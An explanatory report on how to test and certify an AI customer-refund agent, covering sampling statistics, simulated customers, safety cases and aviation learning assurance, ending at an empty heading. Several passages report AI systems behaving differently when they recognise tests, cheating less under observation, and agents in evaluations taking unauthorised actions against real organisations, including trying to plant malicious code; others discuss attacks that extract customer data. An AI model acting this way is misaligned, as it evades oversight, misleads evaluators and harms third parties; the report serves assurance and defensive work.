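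In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular answer from the model's token probabilities. A disclosure can take many forms, so the refund agent's vendor would have to repeat each request many times instead. Jones and colleagues also tried this, with 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 requests, and the forecasts remained accurate. For the refund agent, 1,000 requests with 100 runs each would cost 10,000 euros, and 100 runs are too few to measure a probability of 10^−4. The vendor could save money by dropping requests early if they show no sign of trouble.

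### Looking for failures on purpose

Testing risky conversations more often than they occur also finds failures sooner. Suppose 1 real conversation in 100 mentions another person, and the vendor tests 1,000 such conversations and finds 20 disclosures, or 2%. Weighting that rate by 1% corrects for the uneven sampling, so these conversations add about 2% × 1% = 0.02% to the overall disclosure rate. An ordinary random sample would need about 100,000 conversations to include 1,000 of them. This is a simple case of importance sampling, which Durand and colleagues' statistical verifier also uses.

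Setting the weights requires knowing how often each kind of conversation occurs in real use. The other 99% of conversations also need their own bound. If the vendor tests none of them, the 0.02% is only part of the disclosure rate, and the total could still exceed R3's limit.

In adversarial search, a person or another model repeatedly rewords a message to try to make the agent disclose something it shouldn't. If the search succeeds, the vendor knows that a disclosure is possible and can look for the cause. But nobody knows how often a customer would send that message, so the vendor can't weight the result or report a failure rate. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Even if 3,000 attempts produce no disclosure, the vendor can't use them to set an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate,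 because the attempts weren't a random sample of what customers write.

A low failure rate per conversation gives little reassurance against hostile customers, who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 2,995 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The zero-failure calculation uses the same arithmetic. The shop can reduce the risk by enforcing a limit in code on the number of conversations per account.

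### Claims that remain out of reach

Testing can't show that the agent never discloses data, because the bound on the failure rate, 3 ÷ n, never reaches zero. That requirement, like R1, needs a rule in code. Testing also can't rule out a message that makes the agent disclose data every time, because the bound applies to the average conversation and the sample may not contain that message.

Testing also cannot establish rates far below 1 ÷ n unless nearly all the confidence comes from another source. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the agent discloses data at most once in 10 million conversations, and wants to show that the rate is at most one in a million. Under the conservative Bayesian method, 3,000 conversations without a disclosure raise the guaranteed confidence in that limit from 75% to 75.05%. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that an assessor of conventional software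 must essentially believe in a very low failure rate beforehand to be confident of it after a short test.

One option is to design the agent's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on a very low failure rate. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the shop can make the order lookup return only the logged-in customer's own records. The model can't disclose a record it never receives, so the tests for R3 can concentrate on the remaining cases, such as gift orders and customers who share an account.

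## Deciding whether test results hold in use

An agent that passes R2 (at least 85% of eligible requests resolved correctly) and R3 (at most one disclosure of another customer's data in 1,000 conversations) has met them only for the requests and settings the vendor tested. Real customers may behave differently from the test customers, and attackers look for failures. The model may act differently in testing because it recognises a test. The vendor may also have been mistaken about how the test was set up. More test runs don't solve these problems, because they only make the estimates for the tested population more precise.

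### Simulated customers and real ones

R2's requests come from last quarter's inbox, but most refund conversations take several messages, so the test needs a stand-in for the customer after the first message. Vendors often use a second language model for this, as τ-bench does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks with 31 simulated customers dealing with the same agent.

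The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often just asked for help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were more likely to accuse the agent of something. Telling one simulator to behave more like a person made some of these features more realistic but made it less like a person overall.

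Tests with simulated customers can underestimate an agent's success rate as well as overestimate it. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants from the United States it was 45.2%. These averages are close, but at a given level of difficulty the two rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. At the level where the agent solved tasks 60% of the time with simulated customers, it solved them 39% of the time with people. It never solved the hardest tasks in five trial runs with simulated customers, but solved them 31% of the time with people. The selection of tasks probably explains part of this second gap, because an agent that solves a task one time in five would still fail all five runs about a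 third of the time.

The success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal this difference. Participants in both studies were playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake may differ further.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This can reveal large gaps between the two sets of results. If the refund agent resolves 90 of 100 requests with simulated customers and 80 of 100 with people, the difference is 10 points, give or take about 10. A vendor that can afford 470 conversations with people should base R2 on those alone.

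### Correcting for the mix of requests

The mix of requests can change even if each customer behaves as expected. The vendor can correct for this by weighting each kind of request by its share of live traffic:

success rate in use = sum over all kinds of (share of live requests × success rate on that kind)

An agent that resolves 95% of ordinary returns and 45% of gift returns meets R2 when gift returns make up 10% of requests, as they did last quarter. If gift returns make up 30% in January, its overall resolution rate falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%, and it no longer meets R2.

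If the vendor tested 180 ordinary returns and 20 gift returns, about 90% of the variance in the January estimate comes from the 20 gift returns, so the vendor should test more of them before January. The correction also works only for differences that somebody has listed.

Replaying real conversations avoids the need for a list of test scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

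For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. One forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

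The shop could replay conversations that customers had with its staff or with an earlier agent. It would have to stop after each new reply, because the customer's next message responded to the original reply. It would also have to simulate the tools, because the real refund tool would pay customers again.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The refund agent might notice that the order number is TEST-0041, or that every parcel arrived on the same day. All the calculations so far assume that the agent is as likely to fail on a request in a test as in use. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, that assumption is false even if the sample of requests is perfectly representative.

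Suppose the agent falsely promises money in 1% of conversations that it takes for tests and 10% of the others. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of live conversations for tests. The failure rates are then:

in tests: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

Models can easily recognise many tests when asked. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own recorded runs, and it classified 99 to 100% of runs from conventional test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions. It raised the subject less often without being asked. In its written reasoning, it mentioned an alignment test in 27% of runs designed to reveal scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) and in 0.018% of real conversations. Both rates for replayed conversations were close to those for real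 ones.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 connects awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how much behaviour changed or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model voiced its awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

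Such percentages depend heavily on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from LASR Labs, finds that changing which model wrote the "real use" transcripts can change which models rank as most aware of being tested. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) controlled for prompt format, the best open model scored only 0.622, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the apparent awareness in open models may therefore be recognition of benchmark formatting.

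The evidence on behaviour is also mixed. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares this result with a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" for Opus 4.8.

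Some later results are less reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a task designed to tempt them into cheating was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and measured this change on only one task.

Recognising a test can also make a model do worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points. Models succeeded in 61% of runs when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite behaviour. The real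 situations matched the test only approximately.

Recognising a test changes some agents' behaviour much more than others', and the effect also varies between tests, so the vendor has to measure it for its own agent. It can replace giveaways such as "TEST-0041" with realistic data, run a sample of requests, and run them again with a line that identifies the conversation as a test. If the failure rates differ, the vendor can't assume that its ordinary test results apply in use. If the rates don't differ, the agent may still have recognised the test both times, so the vendor also needs a comparison with live conversations.

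### Claims about attackers

Attackers can keep trying, so a claim about how well an agent resists them has to state how much effort they made. Otherwise, a vendor could truthfully report very different figures for the same agent. If a skilled person has a 2% chance of extracting another customer's data in each hour of trying, the chance is 15% over an eight-hour day and 55% over a 40-hour week.

The shop could therefore add a requirement, for example: "At most 10% of attacks obtain another customer's data, shown at 95% confidence. Each attack is made by a skilled tester who has read the agent's instructions and has eight hours, 50 conversations and a language model to write messages." Each attack now counts as one run. By the zero-failure calculation, 29 attacks by different testers are enough if none succeeds. The result applies only to attackers like these testers, so it doesn't cover a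 criminal group that can spend a month on an attack.

Attackers also share what they find. If somebody publishes a message that works half the time and 200 of next month's 20,000 conversations contain it, the shop can expect about 100 disclosures, while R3 allows 20. The testers' language model will become outdated, so the claim should state which model they used and when they ran the attacks. A limit in the order lookup lasts longer, because it doesn't depend on how well anybody writes.

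### When the declared conditions are false

A test report may be wrong about the conditions in which the tests ran. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The earliest incidents occurred in April 2026, and Anthropic discovered them in July. Until then, both companies wrongly believed that these tests ran in an isolated environment, so a report saying so would have been false.

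The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had left internet access on deliberately and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

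The rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) doesn't apply to the models' public versions, because the filters were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. A confidence interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow even for the rate in AISI's own setup. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but supporting that claim with a rate would require runs with the safeguards on.

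For the refund agent, the vendor should list the model version, settings, instructions, tools, limits, filters and network access. Before the first run, the vendor should check that the setup matches the list. An attempt to reach an outside website should fail. A test refund should appear in the test database and not at the bank, and a test email should arrive in a dummy mailbox.

The vendor should then compare the list with the live system. Suppose the live agent has a filter that blocks any reply containing an address, and the tests ran without it. The agent will probably disclose less data in use than in the tests, which would make the R3 result too pessimistic. But it may also resolve fewer requests, because the filter can block a legitimate email that confirms where to send a return, and the R2 result would then be too optimistic.

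### Changes that void a claim

A correct list of conditions still becomes outdated. The shop and the vendor can agree beforehand which changes void which results:

| Change | Results that lapse | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | All results from runs with the model, and the judge's error rates | New random samples for R2 and R3, all hazard scenarios, the attacks |
| Instructions or descriptions of tools | The same | The same |
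| Code of one tool | That tool's unit tests, and results from runs that used it | The unit tests, and conversations that use the tool |
| Refund policy or another data source | R2, because the right answers may differ | A check of the grader, then the affected requests |
| Filters, permissions or network access | Any result that depended on them | The setup checks, and R2 and R3 if replies can change |
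| Mix of requests | R2's overall rate, but not the rate for each kind of request | More runs of the kinds that have grown |

Recorded runs show which conversations used a tool. If the vendor changes the address tool and 5% of requests use it, the vendor can rerun that 5% and combine the new results with the old results for the rest, using the weighting formula above. The vendor has to rerun each of these conversations from start to finish, because what the tool returns can change how the model acts afterwards.

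After a change to the model or the instructions, the vendor can't safely leave any requests out, but can choose their order. It makes sense to start with the hazards and scenarios that failed before, and to stop if something serious goes wrong. A failure in these scenarios can be reason to reject an update, but running them can't replace the full R2 test.

### Measuring live conversations

Once the agent is in use, the shop can measure its failure rate directly. Live conversations involve real customers and the real setup, so they give a model that behaves differently under test much less evidence that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues apply the same graders before and after release, which shows how accurate the pre-release forecast was.

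For R2, employees could grade 400 randomly chosen eligible requests a month, including those that customers abandoned. At five minutes each, this takes 33 hours. If the agent resolved 326 or fewer correctly, the whole 95% interval for its success rate lies below 85% and it fails the check. An agent whose true success rate had fallen to 80% would fail in about four months out of five.

For R3, a program can search the replies in all 20,000 monthly conversations. If the program can detect 80% of disclosures and reports none in a month, the upper limit on the disclosure rate at 95% confidence is about 1 in 5,300, far below the 1 in 1,000 that R3 allows. With nine reported disclosures, the limit would still be just below 1 in 1,000.

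But every failure found this way has happened to a real customer, and R3 permits about 20 disclosures a month. The shop should therefore test first and then let the agent handle perhaps 5% of conversations, which reduces the limit to about one disclosure a month.

### An expiry date and what it costs

Results should also expire after a set period, even if nobody has recorded a change. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the instructions may explain part of this. The conditions need a review date too. AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

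The shop can treat a result as out of date three months after its last test run, or earlier if a change in the table affects it or the live check fails. Three months matches the quarter from which R2 draws its requests. While a result is out of date, the shop can return to the last tested version, if the provider still offers that model, or have an employee approve every refund. At one minute each, approving 5,000 refunds a month takes about 19 hours a week.

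Grading time depends mostly on how often the vendor changes the agent. A full R2 test takes 470 runs and 39 hours of grading, so four tests a year take about 157 hours. A vendor that edits the instructions every week would need about 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. If it releases its edits together once a month, it needs 470 hours a year. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait for the monthly release, so the shop can deploy them immediately and have employees approve refunds until the test is finished. To avoid unannounced model updates, the shop should ask the provider for a fixed model version and a warning before that version is withdrawn.

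## Assembling the evidence into a coverage claim

The refund agent's vendor now has tested code, graded conversations, an estimate of the grader's errors and a list of test conditions. The shop still needs to know how these support each requirement, and where they don't. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. When the claim concerns safety, they call it a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry.

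R3, for example, allows the agent to disclose another customer's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. The claim is that one particular version of the agent meets R3. The evidence is a set of 2,995 conversations in which the grader found no disclosure. The argument is that the vendor drew these conversations at random, and that 2,995 without a disclosure are just enough for the 95% confidence R3 requires. The vendor assumes that next quarter's customers will write much like last quarter's. The case also records doubts and the answers to them. One doubt is that the grader might overlook a disclosure. The vendor planted some disclosures and the grader missed some of them, which weakens the claim.

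It is easy to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for not explaining why its evidence supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The vendor would make the same mistake if it wrote "0 disclosures in 2,995 runs" under R3 without explaining how it chose the runs.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

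Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and ends with a template argument that the developers fill in. One of their examples is a car that must detect pedestrians:

1. Scoping. The team decides which of the car's safety requirements the component has to meet. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
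2. Requirements. Engineers translate this into something measurable, such as a position within 5 pixels of the true one and an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the lighting or the person's pose. Experts or simulations check that the translation keeps the original intention.
3. Data. The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. It might require pictures from all times of day, for example. It then assembles separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
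4. Learning. The developers train several candidate models, test them on the internal test set, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data. Each requirement needs at least one check.
6. Deployment. The team builds the model into the larger system and tests the two together.

Test results enter the argument in the last three stages. The results from stage 5 are the strongest evidence about the model itself, because the developers have never seen the verification data, so they can't have tuned the model to it. The refund agent's vendor also needs to keep its test requests from the people who build the agent. If the person who writes the agent's instructions sees the 200 requests for R2, they can add a sentence for each one the agent fails, and its score will rise without it getting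 much better at handling new requests.

Hawkins and colleagues also want the verification results to cover the conditions named in the requirements and the relevant combinations of those conditions. They list neuron-coverage tools such as *DeepXplore* as possible evidence, but later experiments give a reviewer little reason to rely on neuron coverage.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, which is a lot of work for a component with a single function.

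AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples before release, so it only partly fits a language model that the vendor rents from a provider. The provider controls most of stages 3 and 4. The vendor can complete the other four stages, but it has to state an assumption in place of the evidence about training.

### Safety cases for language models

A general-purpose language model has no single job from which to derive requirements, so researchers began with harms the model might cause and often argued that it lacked the ability to cause them. When AISI announced its research on safety cases, it considered this kind of argument sufficient for certain severe risks from the models of the time, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It didn't expect the argument to work for much more capable models. AISI researchers have since helped to sketch a control argument,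 published in 2025, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

The refund agent needs both kinds of reasoning. The argument for R1 rests on inability, because the tool won't pay more than 200 euros on an order without approval. R2 needs the other kind, because the shop wants the agent to be able to issue refunds.

OpenAI has proposed making the case earlier, while a model is still in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which showed that models can cause harm before release.

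The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under them, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes meant to contain them, and have a monitor that can pause a run automatically. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress, and store transcripts where nobody can change them afterwards. The refund agent's vendor could store its transcripts this way cheaply, and a reviewer could then check that it hadn't deleted failed runs.

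These guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that following them fully would be far better than current practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

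Moving the case into training partly answers a criticism that Feakins and colleagues made in March. They found that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argued from tests of a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence.

The refund agent's vendor can't use a model developer's safety case for its own product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that introduced the idea to AI developers, doesn't cover companies that build products on frontier models. But the vendor can follow the aviation example by including its design decisions in its own safety case, such as the refund tool's limit and an order lookup that returns only the customer's own records.

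### The refund agent's finished claim

Suppose the vendor finished its tests on 29 May. Its claim could read:

- Scope: This claim covers the May version of the refund agent, with the model version, settings, instructions, tools and filters in the attached list. It lapses on 29 August, or earlier if a change on the agreed list affects a result.
- R1 (no customer receives more than 200 euros on an order without approval): Met. The refund tool enforces the limit and passed all five tests. A reviewer confirmed that every payment goes through this tool and that approvals come from the shop's own records. One route remains open: the agent can still promise money in an email.
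- R2 (at least 85% of eligible requests resolved correctly): Met, if the employees graded accurately. They judged 180 of 200 runs correct, each on a different request from a random sample of last quarter's (95% interval: 85.1% to 93.4%). A simulated customer wrote every message after the first. If the 180 passes had come from our language-model judge, R2 would be unproven, because that judge accepts many bad runs and the lower limit would be about 76%.
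- R3 (at most 1 disclosure in 1,000 conversations): Met, if the grader finds every disclosure. It found none in 2,995 separate conversations, randomly chosen from last quarter's. But it found only 16 of 20 planted disclosures. At that detection rate, the upper limit is 1 in 800 and R3 is unproven. We make no claim about customers who try to trick the agent.
- R4 (fair treatment): Untested. The shop has not yet decided what "fair" means here.

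If the vendor linked a pleasant conversation to R4, it could claim "100% of requirements covered" for almost the same work. The shop would then have little to decide except whether to trust the vendor.

With the longer claim, the shop can let the agent pay refunds of up to 200 euros unsupervised, because that limit doesn't depend on the model. The shop can also insist on a fixed template for refund emails before launch. For R2, it can estimate how long correcting mistakes will take. If it receives 5,000 eligible requests a month, the agent will probably mishandle about 500, and perhaps as many as 745 at the lower end of the interval. At ten minutes each, correcting 745 mistakes would take 124 hours, while handling all 5,000 requests by hand would take 833. This favours the agent, provided customers or employees notice the mistakes.

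R3 needs more evidence. If the grader finds 80% of disclosures, another 749 conversations without a detected disclosure would be enough and would cost about 75 euros. But the grader found 16 of 20 planted disclosures, which is also compatible with a detection rate of 58%. At that rate, R3 would require about 5,160 conversations in total. The shop might therefore ask the vendor to plant more disclosures first. The shop's next step for R4 is to define fairness.

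### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check a coverage claim by asking the following questions, starting with those where a bad answer can make the rest of the review pointless.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the vendor test the version it is selling? | The model, the instructions or a tool has changed, and nobody has repeated the affected tests |
| 2. Which conversations does each failure rate refer to? | The vendor names no population, or only "typical customer requests" |
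| 3. When did the vendor choose the requirements and tests? | It changed some of them after seeing results and made no fresh runs |
| 4. How many different requests did the runs use? | The vendor ran 100 scenarios 30 times each and counted 3,000 independent runs |
| 5. How often does the grader pass a run that people know is bad? | Nobody has measured it |
| 6. How did the vendor score crashes, cheating and unclear cases? | It left them out |
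| 7. What is the strongest evidence against the claim? | The vendor recorded none |
| 8. When does the claim lapse? | It has no expiry date |

A reviewer can withhold approval without rejecting the agent. The reviewer can often fix a bad answer to question 4 by recalculating the interval, and a bad answer to question 5 by having people grade a sample. Bad answers to questions 1 to 3 usually require new runs. The vendor's original trace table, with its March result for R2, would have failed at question 1.

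### Confirmation bias and confidence figures

People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that framing the task this way may encourage motivated reasoning rather than an objective assessment of risk. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the same objection to conventional safety cases in 2011.

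The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A careful search for hazards could have revealed the problem, but the safety case had become largely paperwork.

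Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety". They see the same concern in an objection by Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is good practice, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to work that way too, so developers need something that makes bad practice harder.

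Independent review is the obvious safeguard, but it also failed for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for supporting the work without properly checking it. For the refund agent, the shop should choose and pay the reviewer. The reviewer should have access to all recorded runs and grade some of them without seeing the vendor's verdicts.

Another safeguard is to record evidence against the claim. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby make doubts, which they call defeaters, an explicit part of the case, along with how the developers resolved them. The four disclosures that the grader missed are evidence against the refund agent's claim. A vendor could still list only the doubts it knows how to answer, so the reviewer should add some too. A more radical idea is to replace the safety case with a risk case, which sets out the dangers. According to Feakins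 and colleagues, industry authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this idea.

Confidence figures for a whole case are harder to defend. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of four assumptions. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 66%. Otherwise it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and usually nobody knows how the assumptions are related. The 90% figures are also mostly guesses. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway showed in 2017 that proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments can produce implausible results.

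The 95% in R2 and R3 has a firmer basis, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that the grader is wrong or that customers have changed. The vendor should therefore state in words that it assumes the grader is right and customers haven't changed, rather than combine everything into one percentage.

A case can help the people who write it even if it has no defensible overall figure. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him consider failures that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use, which is the difficulty with R3.

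### A certificate with several acceptable behaviours

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose a more formal alternative in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026). A certification authority draws up a graph of checks covering four dimensions: the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its replies, and what the application produces or decides. Since a language model may behave acceptably in several ways, the graph contains several routes to a certificate. For example, a model that writes a configuration file for a service might guard against failures by running several copies of the service or by using an automatic load balancer. An accredited laboratory identifies which method the model chose and runs the checks for it. The authority issues a certificate if the application passes every check on at least one route.

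This suits agents well. A customer with a damaged parcel might correctly get a refund or be handed over to a person, and the graph can include both routes. Writing the routes down also lets outsiders object to a specific one.

The pass marks in the experiments are much less convincing. Bena and colleagues tested three parts of an application that checks the security of cloud systems. One part recommends checks from a list. When it used a model from Mistral, shuffling the list changed an average of 64% of its recommendations. Their example certificate records this figure but sets no limit on it.

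The other two parts needed only one success in several attempts. The part that explains results needed one readable explanation out of five for each result, but failed. The part that writes configuration files needed one secure file out of ten. With the older model CodeLlama and one version of the prompt, it passed with exactly one. An application that writes a secure file only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing this test.

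Bena and colleagues note that developers often generate several outputs and use the best one. That could justify the rule if a checker reliably picks the secure file, but then the certificate should cover the checker too. The rule amounts to pass@k, which doesn't suit an agent that issues refunds. The scheme allows a stricter standard because its checks can include thresholds. An authority could require the whole 95% interval for R2 to lie at or above 85%.

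The scheme also handles negative evidence differently from an assurance case, which would list a failed check as an open doubt. The laboratory instead removes failed checks from the final graph and tracks them separately. A careful buyer can still find out what is missing because the certificate includes the original graph. Similarly, if a provider keeps its training secret, the authority can leave that area out or rely on any available documentation.

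Bena and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still has limited practical use, partly because the authority has to write out all the acceptable behaviours by hand. Different runs of the process may also verify different behaviours, so two laboratories could issue different certificates for the same application. For the refund agent, the graph could be a good way to record which outcomes count as correct under R2, but the shop would still need the population, the number of runs and the grader's error rates.

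## What regulators and certifiers accept

The shop can judge the vendor's claim itself, but it may prefer to rely on an outside body. Aviation regulators ask for the most detailed evidence about learned components, but their methods so far suit small networks with one fixed job. Certificates for language-model applications and agents are already on sale, though a buyer has to ask how much testing supports them.

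### Learning assurance in European aviation

Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace code to requirements, which nobody can do for a neural network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, and calls this learning assurance. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also perform as required, handle data it hasn't seen before and withstand disturbances.

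The applicant declares the operating conditions early on. A camera system that looks for runways might be restricted to daylight, altitudes below 3,000 feet and visibility of at least five kilometres. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from researchers at the German Aerospace Center, criticises the lack of further guidance on this step and proposes a standard table for it. The refund agent's ten conditions, with four values each, would fit in that table.

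The data must be complete, meaning they cover all the declared conditions. One method EASA suggests is to divide the conditions into boxes and count the examples in each. With ten bands each for altitude, time of day and visibility, there are 1,000 boxes, and a reviewer can look for empty ones. The refund agent's conditions would make more than a million boxes. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work and nobody can list every possible background in a picture.

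The data also have to be representative, so the mix of examples should match real use. For simple conditions, EASA mentions standard statistical tests such as the chi-square test. If 10% of real refund requests concern gifts, this test would flag a sample of 200 with 30 gift requests, but not one with 25.

EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model can do on new data from its operating conditions. A simple bound uses fresh test examples. With 95% confidence:

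true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(20) ÷ (2 × number of examples))

If a network gets 2% of 10,000 pictures wrong, its true error rate is at most 3.2%, provided the pictures are independent random draws from the operating conditions and the developers didn't use them in training. The refund agent's vendor already has a tighter bound of this kind. For 180 successes in 200 runs, the same formula gives a success rate of at least 81.3%, while the vendor's Wilson interval starts at 85.1%.

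Robustness tests check how the model responds to small disturbances and unusual conditions, such as camera glare or, for the refund agent, a message full of typing errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that applicants must document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run. EASA doesn't regulate shops, but if it did, a vendor that rents its language model couldn't complete learning assurance for the refund agent, because it can't document how the model was produced.

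### Limits on what EASA will accept

EASA's 2024 paper initially excludes learned components at Levels A and B, the two most critical. EASA has little operational experience with its own guidance and doesn't yet have an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It also won't let an applicant justify a lower level for the learned component by arguing that other parts of the system might catch its mistakes.

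Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the permitted method as offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and the model stops learning before anyone uses it. The 2024 paper also allows unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, but only at Level D, where a failure has minor effects. It leaves reinforcement learning for later. Today's language models usually go through reinforcement learning, which puts them outside these limits.

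An approval doesn't automatically carry over after a change. If an applicant moves a model from one airport to another, it has to collect new data and repeat most of the checks on the model. If it moves the same model to a different onboard computer, it can keep the data and the training results but has to check the installed version again. The refund agent's vendor would rarely know that its model had moved to a different computer, because the provider runs the model.

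### What the newer proposals change for language models

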